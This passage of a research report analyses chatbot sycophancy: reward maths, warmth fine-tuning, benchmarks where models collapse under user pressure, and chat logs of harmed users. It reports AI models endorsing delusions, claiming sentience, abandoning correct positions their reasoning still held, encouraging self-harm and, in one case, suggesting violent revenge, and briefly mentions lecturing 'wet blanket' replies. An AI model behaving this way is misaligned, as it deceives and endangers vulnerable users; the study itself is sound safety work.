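(share agreeing after training) − (share agreeing before) = Cov(*A*, exp(*βr*)) / *Z*

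where Cov is the covariance over the base model's replies. In words, training makes the model more sycophantic exactly when agreeing replies carry more than their share of the exponential weight. In the example at strength 1, the covariance is 0.361 and *Z* is 1.515. Dividing one by the other gives 0.238, which is the rise from 30% to 54%.

For weak optimisation the result reduces to a comparison of averages. If *p* is the share of base replies that agree, the change is approximately

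*β* · *p*(1 − *p*) · (mean reward of agreeing replies − mean reward of correcting replies)

so sycophancy rises if agreeing replies score higher on average. Shapira and colleagues call the difference in brackets the mean reward gap.

When the base model almost never agrees, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears. The increase is small in percentage points, but the ratio matters more for rare harm. If the base model endorses a dangerous belief once in 10,000 replies, the same reward gap at strength 2 raises the rate to about 7 in 10,000, so a large service would send about seven times as many of these replies.

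Strong optimisation can make the behaviour with the lower average score more common, because the exponential gives so much weight to the best-scoring replies. Suppose that agreeing always earns 1, while correcting earns 0 nine times out of ten and 3 the tenth time. Corrections average only 0.3, and optimisation at strength 0.5 raises agreement from 30% to 34%. At strength 2, the few high-scoring corrections carry most of the weight, and agreement falls to 7%. A few agreeing replies with very high scores would have the opposite effect. A developer who knows only the average scores therefore can't be sure what strong optimisation will do.

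### Why raters might reward agreement

Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement but cannot create one, so the preference has to come from the ratings. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can produce the gap. For these mixed pairs, Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias as

*B* = average of ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

where *P* is the probability that raters choose the agreeing reply. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the mean reward gap is positive exactly when *B* is positive. If the formula fits only roughly, the same conclusion holds as long as *B* is large enough compared with the error.

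*B* can be negative even when raters choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine tenths of the mixed pairs, and 1% of the time in the rest. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons, but *B* is about −0.09 and the reward model scores correction higher on average. The few cases in which raters firmly reject a false agreement therefore do much to keep sycophancy down.

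Evidence that raters prefer agreement goes back several years. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy tended to increase with model size. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants in 2023 and then examined the preference data. Raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views, and Shapira and colleagues add that this held after Sharma's group controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters working under prolonged stress are another source of bias, but they have no data yet.

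Raters may choose an agreeable reply because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistaken belief. The second reason should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such data produces more sycophantic models, but they did not test this. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are data of this kind, since users rate replies to their own prompts.

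People also seem to like using sycophantic chatbots. In *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported an experiment with 2,405 people. According to Lee's summary in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026), those who had talked once with a sycophantic chatbot trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains a chatbot on approval or repeat use would therefore probably reward sycophancy without intending to.

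A balanced set of users would not remove this bias. Raters who reward agreement with the user will reward one reply to a supporter of a policy and the opposite reply to an opponent, and the reward model can learn from both to score agreement highly.

### What public reward models score highly

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt they generated 128 replies, half with instructions to support the user's view and half with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

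On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model with "Are you sure?" On the other 60% to 70%, the correcting replies scored higher, so the theory predicts that training would make a model less sycophantic there.

Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction with a simple form of optimisation, in which a model writes several replies and the software keeps the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. They also compared two published versions of a Llama 3 model, from before and after reinforcement learning, and found the later version more sycophantic.

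The 30% to 40% may be too high or too low, because the two sets of replies differed in more than agreement. A model told to support the user tends to write in an encouraging style, and the reward models may have been scoring that style. The reward models were also small and public, and companies don't publish theirs. The second experiment is reassuring on the main point, though, because the model wrote its replies without being told to agree or correct, and the measured gap still predicted the direction of the change.

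### Agreement as a by-product of warmth

A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without any raters or reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations, then asked them questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

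The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on every set of questions, and the gap widened when the user offered a wrong answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

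Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. When they fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who checked only for refusals would have missed the problem.

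Nobody had trained these models to endorse false beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues had expected the effect because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and a model trained on human writing could learn both habits together. If that is right, models learn to associate warmth with agreement during pre-training, and post-training that makes them warmer also makes them more likely to agree.

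A system prompt that asks for warmth can also make a model less accurate. In a preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the group gave two of the original models such a prompt. When users stated false beliefs, errors rose by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 points for Llama 70B, though less consistently than after fine-tuning.

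The OECD's incident database includes an entry on the study, titled *Study Finds Warmer AI Chatbots Make More Mistakes and Spread Misinformation*. The entry classes the study as an AI incident because, according to its AI-generated reasoning, the findings demonstrate realised harm. But the wrong answers went to researchers asking test questions, so the database recorded a disposition as if it were an event.

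### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

A disposition should show up across many contexts of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models real requests for personal advice and compared their replies with people's. People approved of the user's conduct 39% of the time, and the models approved more often. Lee reads the gap as 49 percentage points, which would put the models at about 88%. English-language reports say "49% more often", which would put them at about 58%. Cheng's group also gave the models about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum. Most commenters had judged the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

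In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how long newer models hold a correct position against a user who won't accept it. Each of their 200 opening questions contains a hidden assumption, either a false fact or a stereotype. Another model plays the user and answers every correction with a new argument, for up to 25 exchanges. A model "collapses" when it states the false assumption as a general truth in its own voice.

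| Model | False fact, collapsed within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

These figures are cumulative, so they would rise even if the risk per turn stayed constant. They include questions the model didn't know the answer to in the first place, at most 8% for these models. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which may have favoured its own results. A human annotator agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample.

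All four models often gave in under this pressure, but they differed a great deal, so companies evidently have some control over the tendency. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies that discourage or lecture the user. The reported improvement is compatible with the first finding, because a model may flatter people much less in ordinary use and still give way to someone who argues for 25 turns.

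Most of the collapses are hard to attribute to missing knowledge. A model's written reasoning isn't a complete record of how it arrives at a reply, but where Tang and colleagues could read it, the correct position was still there in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in at the twelfth turn. Its reasoning at that point described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out.

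Emotional appeals weakened the model's position most often, in 44% of the turns in which the simulated user made one. This fits the warmth experiment, where errors increased most when users expressed sadness. The tendency to agree seems to be strongest when users are upset and most need an honest answer.

Tang and colleagues also tested three versions of Olmo 3, a small open model. On the stereotype questions, the version without post-training collapsed in 8% of conversations, the version trained to follow instructions in 44%, and the one trained to reason in 62%. The version without post-training often repeated itself and didn't engage with the user at all, and Tang and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the others, so these results aren't direct evidence that post-training creates the tendency.

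### Finding agreement inside the model

If sycophancy is a stable feature of a trained model, researchers should be able to find a mechanism in the network that produces it. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for such a mechanism in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named a wrong answer.

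Chen and colleagues ran each question with and without the user's opinion, and copied activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time. If copying a layer restored the correct answer, that layer carried the user's influence. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the opinion began to take effect around layer 12, and the model settled on an answer at layer 17. A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between words, carried the opinion in the earlier layers. Switching these heads off removed most of the sycophancy, and the model still answered neutral questions almost as well as before. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

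The same heads were involved when the questions had no answer options, when the user objected only after a correct reply, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. This is good evidence of a tendency that isn't limited to one wording. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer, although to the user the chatbot would seem to back down in both cases.

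### One disposition or several?

Other experiments also suggest that "sycophancy" covers several separate tendencies. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. For each behaviour, they found a direction in the model's activations, much as Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis, and then pushed the activations along that direction.

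The three directions were largely independent. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, pushing along the direction for false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 17 percentage points on average across the layers. The larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged 1 point. Removing the direction for praise did not affect the researchers' ability to detect either kind of agreement. A developer could therefore stop a chatbot from praising every question without making it any less likely to confirm a delusion.

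Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers could raise and lower "sycophancy" as a whole. A direction averaged over several behaviours overlaps with the direction for each one, so steering a model along it changes them all together, even if they are separate.

Whether a chatbot gives in on facts and on opinions through the same mechanism can depend on the model. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared the directions in two models' internal representations that correspond to each kind of giving in. In Gemma 3 12B the two directions nearly coincided, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). In Llama 3.1 8B the similarity was −0.11. Pushing Llama along the opinion direction changed how often it gave in on opinions by 59 points, compared with only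 19 points for the fact direction.

The rate of agreement also depends heavily on the questions and on how the user expresses the belief. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's wrong answer 72% of the time on one set of questions and 0.9% of the time on another. In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash adopted 31% of the wrong answers that the user stated plainly, but only 10% of those the user expressed as a conviction.

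Some models agree much more readily with users who doubt an event will happen than with users who expect it. In *CheatBench* (2026), a user asks for the probability of an event and reveals a belief about it. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved their estimates 1% to 7% of the available distance towards a user who expected the event, but 22% to 34% towards one who doubted it. For example, a model that started at 60% might move to 62% for the first user and 42% for the second. DeepSeek moved about half the available distance in either direction. A general tendency towards caution may explain part of the first three models' apparent agreement.

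Another test in *CheatBench* shows how easily researchers can mistake something else for sycophancy. Models gave lower odds that the AI bubble would burst when users said they were about to invest in an AI company, and also when users planned to bet against one. Sycophancy would explain only the first result, because users betting against a company would have wanted higher odds.

A model may also have good reason to change its answer. If a user says she has worked with a machine for twenty years and it doesn't behave as the model claims, her remark is evidence and deserves some weight. *BASIL* (2025) makes this objection to tests that only count how often a model switches answers. The objection is weaker against the results of Tang and colleagues, because their simulated users were always wrong and the models often gave in even though their reasoning still contained the correct position.

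The word "disposition" still fits, because the same disposition can arise from different mechanisms. One glass may be fragile because it is thin and another because it has a crack. But a description of a chatbot's disposition needs to specify the context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a strong disposition to accept a user's wrong answer on one set of image questions and practically none on another, and an average of the two would mainly reflect how many questions of each kind the researchers chose.

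An investigator who suspects sycophancy in an incident therefore can't rely on the model's overall sycophancy score. If a chatbot confirmed a man's belief that his neighbour is poisoning him, the relevant figure is how often the model confirms other frightening beliefs that users state in a similar way. How often it praises poems or changes its answer in a quiz is much weaker evidence.

Separate mechanisms can still share a cause in training. Raters and users may reward praise, comfort and agreement, and a reward model that scores all three highly will strengthen each. In the GPT-4o update, for example, one round of retraining produced flattery, validation of users' doubts and encouragement to act on impulse. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, but this would act on only some of these behaviors.

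## Can a constant tendency to agree cause harm that looks like drift?

A chatbot that agrees with its user equally often throughout a conversation can still do more harm near the end, because by then the user may believe something more dangerous. For example, agreeing that a neighbour's behaviour sounds odd does little damage, but if the user decides a month later that the neighbour is a poisoner, agreeing with that could get someone hurt.

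Let *a* be the share of users' statements that the chatbot endorses, and let *s*ₙ be the share of statements at turn *n* that it would be harmful to endorse. If the chatbot endorses harmful and harmless statements equally readily, the average harm rate at turn *n* is

*a* · *s*ₙ

If *a* stays at 80% while *s*ₙ rises from 1% to 50%, the harm rate rises from 0.8% to 40%. This is drift, because the harm rate rises as the conversation gets longer, even though the model's tendency to agree doesn't change.

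### Twenty small agreements

The user's beliefs might have become more extreme without the chatbot. The chatbot is partly responsible only if its agreement changes what the user believes, though each change can be small.

Take a user who is undecided about a belief and treats each agreement as evidence that favours it by 1.2 to 1. This would be reasonable if the chatbot agreed with 60% of true beliefs and 50% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, the odds after *n* agreements are

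1.2ⁿ to 1

The first agreement raises the user's confidence from 50% to about 55%. Confidence reaches 86% after ten agreements and about 97%, or odds of 38 to 1, after twenty. If the chatbot disagreed in four of the twenty rounds and the user gave those replies their proper weight, confidence would still reach 88%.

The user misjudges how the chatbot behaves. If it agrees with false beliefs as often as with true ones, its agreement is not evidence that a belief is true, and the user should have stayed at 50% confidence. The user makes the mistake worse by counting twenty replies from one chatbot as if they came from twenty independent advisers.

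### A simulated user who follows Bayes' rule

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a fuller version of this argument and ran it on a computer. A simulated user is unsure which of two claims is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. A user who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time and says the opposite otherwise.
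2. The bot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The bot reports one of them. With probability *π*, the sycophancy rate, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if that claim is false. Otherwise it picks one piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot always reports at random and truthfully.

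Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A user who starts at 50% therefore becomes 99% sure of the false claim once the reports supporting it outnumber those opposing it by twelve.

The sycophancy rate never changes during a conversation, and the bot has no aim beyond the current round. Yet its reports can become steadily more misleading. If the user's confidence in the false claim is *q*, the chance that the next report supports that claim is

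*π* · *q* + 0.4 · (1 − *π*)

If a bot has a constant sycophancy rate of 80%, the chance that its reply supports a false claim is 48% when the user is undecided, 72% when the user is 80% sure of the claim, and 87% when the user is 99% sure. If the user grows more confident during a conversation, someone reading the transcript could conclude that the bot had deteriorated, even though its sycophancy rate had not changed.

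Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0 to 100%, and counted how often the user at some point became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This rarely happened with a bot that was never sycophantic. The formula for a random walk gives a chance below 0.8%, however long the conversation lasts. The share was significantly higher at a sycophancy rate of 10% and reached one half at 100%. A bot that always supports the user's opinion gives no information about the world, so users become convinced of the true claim or the false one equally often.

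To separate sycophancy from plain inaccuracy, the researchers also simulated a bot that sometimes made up a random claim, regardless of what the user had said. It misled users too, but less often than the sycophantic bot at every rate above zero. Random errors partly cancel out because they point in both directions, while sycophantic errors reinforce whatever the user currently believes.

Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily, so these percentages are not estimates for real users. They say other settings change the overall rates but not the order of the results.

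### Warned users and truthful bots

Preventing the bot from lying reduced the number of misled users, but it still misled more of them than the impartial bot did. With two pieces of evidence to choose from, a bot has at least one that supports the false claim 64% of the time. If it always picks the piece that best suits the user and reports it accurately, a user who is more than about 71% sure of the false claim will mostly hear evidence for that claim.

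Warning users helped more, and far fewer of them were misled. Warned users knew exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its reports and tried to work out this bot's sycophancy rate along with the truth. At sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%, the share misled was still significantly higher than with an impartial bot, but it fell at higher rates because constant flattery is easy to detect. A truthful sycophantic bot misled warned users more often than a lying one did, probably because careful selection is harder to detect than invention.

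The remaining effect on warned users is small. A general result in probability theory limits how often a Bayesian with a correct picture of the situation can go badly wrong. A user who starts at 50% has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood, averaged over the sycophancy rates the user thinks possible. The "ideal Bayesians" of the title who spiral in large numbers therefore calculate correctly but are wrong about the bot. Real users are probably more like them than like the warned users, because hardly anyone who has heard that chatbots flatter can calculate how much to discount each reply.

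### Do people respond this way?

An experiment with 557 people gives some support for the user's half of the mechanism. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked participants to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot, GPT-5.1, gave them another sequence that followed the rule.

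| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From a fixed random list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| With instructions to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

GPT-5.1, with no instruction to flatter, had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. It closely resembles Chandra's truthful bot, because its examples could mislead only through selection. But a rise of 5.4 points is modest, and participants had little reason to care about even numbers. Beliefs about a spouse or a diagnosis may be harder or easier to shift.

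### Premises that nobody challenges

The chatbot's agreement can also accumulate. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lost in Delusion*, using simulated users in distress. They created 30 fictional people from 40 reported cases in which chatbots reinforced delusions, and had a language model play each person for 16 exchanges with one of six chatbots. Each conversation had two versions. The same user was distressed in both but held a delusion in only one, for example that the chatbot was conscious or that God had chosen the user for a mission. Both versions began with the same neutral exchanges, and the distress then worsened in stages until, in the last four exchanges, the user disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt others.

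Another model scored the replies. The safety intervention score was 1 if a reply urged the user to seek professional, medical or social support, and 0 if it didn't. Separate scores measured how much a reply confirmed the delusion or enabled harm.

The results depended mostly on the chatbot. In the last four exchanges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 urged the user to get help in at least 97% of their replies, whether or not the user was deluded. When each stage of distress lasted equally long, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, did so in 37% of its replies to users who were only distressed and 8% of its replies to users who were also deluded. A failure to recognize distress can't explain this difference. Aquilina and colleagues asked the chatbots to rate the user's distress, and the chatbots gave the highest rating to at least 88% of the messages in the final stage, even when the user was deluded.

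The team had GPT-5.4 mark whether each reply in 50 matched pairs of conversations accepted the user's premises without challenge. For each reply in the final stage, they counted the unbroken run of accepting replies just before it. In the delusional conversations, longer runs went with fewer safety interventions (*r* = −0.443). In the conversations with distress alone, longer runs went with slightly more (*r* = +0.256). After a run of four or more, the chatbots urged the user to seek help 24% of the time in the delusional conversations and 60% of the time in those with distress alone. The contrast makes sense because someone who says he is exhausted and can't cope is usually right, and accepting this gives a chatbot good reason to suggest help, whereas accepting that God is calling the user to a bridge does not.

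Aquilina and colleagues propose that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder for the chatbot to intervene later. If so, a chatbot's response to the same crisis would change during the conversation. But constant tendencies could also produce the correlation between long runs of unchallenged premises and fewer interventions. If one chatbot accepts nearly every premise and almost never intervenes, while another challenges nearly every premise and almost always intervenes, their combined data will show this correlation even though neither chatbot changes. The six chatbots did differ this much, so the correlation is weak evidence that accepting one premise makes the next intervention less likely. A better test would be to replay the final stage with some of one chatbot's earlier replies rewritten.

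### Delusional language in longer simulations

The simulated users in *Lost in Delusion* got worse because their instructions required it, whereas those in *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) were not told whether to get better or worse. The researchers collected posts by 1,166 people who wrote often in Reddit communities about paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality, and by a matched group who wrote about subjects such as cooking and engineering. A small GPT-5 model then imitated each person's style from five of their posts and talked to GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B for 34 turns.

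A classifier gave every turn a score between 0 and 1 for delusion-related language. In conversations based on the first group, the score rose by about 0.02 per turn with all three chatbots. In the comparison group it fell by about 0.013. The score rose most steeply in discussions of whether reality is fake, where the chatbots often replied that it is hard to prove what is real.

The chatbot's replies evidently affected the direction of the trend. When the researchers gave each chatbot the current score of the user's language, the trend reversed and the score fell by slightly under 0.02 per turn. This is an experimental comparison, because the only planned difference was whether the chatbot received the score.

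It is less clear what the score measures. Shimgekar and colleagues trained the classifier to tell posts in the first set of communities from posts in the second, so it may respond partly to the topic. A person who describes feeling detached from her body, and knows that the feeling is a symptom, could score high without having a delusion. The published slopes also combine both sides of the conversation, so they don't show how much of the rise came from the user's language or the chatbot's.

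### What a simulated user leaves out

Simulations can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a spiral, but not how often it does so in real life, because that depends on how people react, which each of these studies had to assume. Chandra's simulated user follows a formula, Aquilina's follows instructions to deteriorate, and Shimgekar's is a language model that may itself tend to go along with whatever the chatbot says. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that two language models might reinforce each other in ways that a person would not.

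The simulated users also have nobody else to talk to. In the simple case, where each agreement counts 1.2 to 1 in favor of the belief, one conversation with a sister whose doubts counted 10 to 1 against it would cancel about 13 agreements. This suggests that isolated users are at greater risk, although none of the three simulations tested that.

### Telling a changing model from a changing user

A conversation can get worse because the user's messages change while the model responds to each of them as it would have at the start. It can also get worse because the model responds differently to the *same* message after a longer history. The model's weights stay the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to vary the history while keeping the user's message fixed, then vary the message while keeping the history fixed.

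The table applies this to the user who suspects his neighbour of poisoning him. Its figures are invented and give the rates at which the chatbot endorses what he says, whether or not the endorsement is harmful.

| History | User's next message | If only the user changes | If only the model's responses change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 4 turns | The one from turn 5 | 2% | 2% |
| First 4 turns | The one from turn 59 | 30% | 2% |
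| First 58 turns | The one from turn 5 | 2% | 30% |
| First 58 turns | The one from turn 59 | 30% | 30% |

An ordinary transcript provides only the first and last rows, which are identical in the two cases. Only the two middle rows, which never occurred in the real conversation, can distinguish the cases.

Real chatbots show both patterns. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month in which a fictional user slides from odd experiences into psychosis. Human raters judged how far each model recognised a mental health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so by the third message. DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 and both Gemini 2.5 models (Pro and Flash) stayed at the lowest level, "naive engagement", for all 30, though their replies became more emotionally supportive. Their naivety was much more dangerous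 by the thirtieth message because the user's scripted messages had grown more alarming. The conversation history had grown longer at the same time, so the design can't show what history alone does to a model.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, varied how much conversation history models received. A researcher had played a vulnerable user who came to believe that the world is a simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an older GPT-5 model. The team then gave five other models the same test messages after none of this conversation, after its first 50 turns, and after all of it. With more history, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to give riskier replies, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. A constant tendency therefore can't fully explain the replies of any of the five, and a long delusional history can make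 a model safer as well as more dangerous. However, the study used only one conversation, which contained both the user's delusional messages and the older model's encouragement, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm. They gave each model the recorded conversation up to a user's message and scored its reply. They then returned to the recording, so the model's reply could not affect later messages. When they added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies to suicidal users that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After the team controlled for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, an extra 100 messages still increased delusional replies by about 4 percentage points but had no detectable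 effect on sycophantic ones. A model's tendency to agree may therefore stay roughly constant while its other behaviour gets worse.

The same study shows why an investigator needs the replay and can't just compare a new model with the original transcript. When Moore and colleagues ran GPT-4o on these conversations, 50% of its replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 86% of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Some drop was expected because the researchers had chosen these passages for their bad replies. The original chatbots may also have had system prompts and stored memories that the replay lacked.

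Replaying recorded messages tests how the model responds, but can't show whether the chatbot changed the user. Statistical work on chat logs suggests that influence runs both ways. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest influence overall was of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. Direct proof that a chatbot changes users would require researchers to vary its replies to people who are becoming delusional and track their beliefs, which Mehta and colleagues rule out as unethical. Experiments on users will probably have to be limited to harmless beliefs, such as a guess about even numbers.

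## What do the records of real incidents show?

Researchers can't ethically provoke a delusion, so they rely on existing records to learn about chatbots and people in crisis. These include conversations donated by users, samples of ordinary chatbot conversations, companies' own estimates, and databases of reported incidents.

### Nineteen people's conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations by 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many of the participants came from a support group, and journalists referred some others. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the messages for which the model was known. Nine participants came to believe in pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. One participant died by suicide while messaging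 the chatbot.

The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote definitions for 28 labels, such as "the assistant offers positive affirmation". Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each label fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. Most labels needed a score of at least 7 to count as a match, and the more sensitive ones needed at least 9.

To check the labels, people rated 560 messages without seeing how Gemini had labeled them. Gemini agreed with the majority of raters 77.9% of the time, but it applied the labels too freely. Among the 280 messages that were chosen at random, it found 49 matches, while the raters found 25, so the shares in the table below may be too high. Some labels are also much less reliable than others.

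| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages, by Gemini's count | Gemini's matches that people confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or the ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Summarised what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

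The shares are averages over participants, so they don't mainly describe the one person who supplied 31% of all the messages.

The study's best-known result is that more than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one marker of sycophancy, though elsewhere the paper gives the figure as more than 70%. The markers include ordinary encouragement such as "You're on the right track", which a chatbot might also give to someone writing a cover letter. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of untroubled users, and they left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The figure is compatible with a strong disposition to agree, but it isn't evidence that these users received more agreement than anyone else.

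Rare, independent errors cannot explain the number of delusional messages in the logs. On average, each participant received about 11,000 chatbot messages, and Gemini marked about 3,100 of them as endorsing a delusion. If each reply had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of endorsing one, a user with 11,000 replies would receive 11 such messages on average, and even the unluckiest of a billion such users would probably receive fewer than 40. The researchers chose these participants because their conversations went badly, but neither that choice nor Gemini's labelling errors could explain the difference between 40 and 3,100. Chance may still have started some of the spirals, for example if later replies built on one unlucky remark.

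### Affection and long conversations

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. This is less direct evidence of a disposition than it appears, because the comparison exaggerates the effect of the user's message. The baseline includes all conversations, even those about physics or career advice. In a conversation that was already romantic, the chatbot might have expressed romantic interest without that message.

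Moore and colleagues also found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average for more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the conversation continued for more than 50% longer.

It is tempting to conclude that affection keeps people talking, but the method can't show this. If a conversation has *L* messages in total and a fraction *f* of them have passed, then

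messages remaining = *L* · (1 − *f*)

If two messages are at the same relative position in their conversations, the one with more messages after it must come from the longer conversation. The result therefore shows little more than that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Affection might prolong a conversation, a long conversation might lead to affection, or some users might be both affectionate and talkative. Only the second of these explanations would be drift. Moore and colleagues say that these topics could promote heavy use or result from it.

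### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every message that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. They did not search for messages that Gemini had missed.

After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot acknowledged their pain in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases, or about seven.

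Its responses to violent thoughts were worse. The chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, a third and 17%. The 17% may be a mistake, since it matches the figure for discouragement. In one case, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, and then take revenge with her at his side if he still wanted to.

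Failures in 10% or 33% of cases are too frequent to be random failures. But the figures depend on very few people. Only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. When people checked ten replies that Gemini had marked as facilitating self-harm and ten it had marked as facilitating violence, they confirmed only three of each. Because the logs contain only one reply to each message, they can't show how the risk was spread across contexts.

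The original files could help with this. When a ChatGPT user asks for a new answer to the same message, the export keeps both answers as separate branches, so each pair shows how the chatbot answered the same message twice. Moore and colleagues needed a single thread for their analysis, so they kept one branch and dropped the others. The pairs would be an imperfect sample, because people mostly ask again when they dislike the first answer.

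The exports also contain hidden entries, typically system or tool messages, which can influence a reply. The researchers removed these entries because users never saw them. Five participants supplied only one conversation each, so any earlier conversations the chatbot remembered are missing too.

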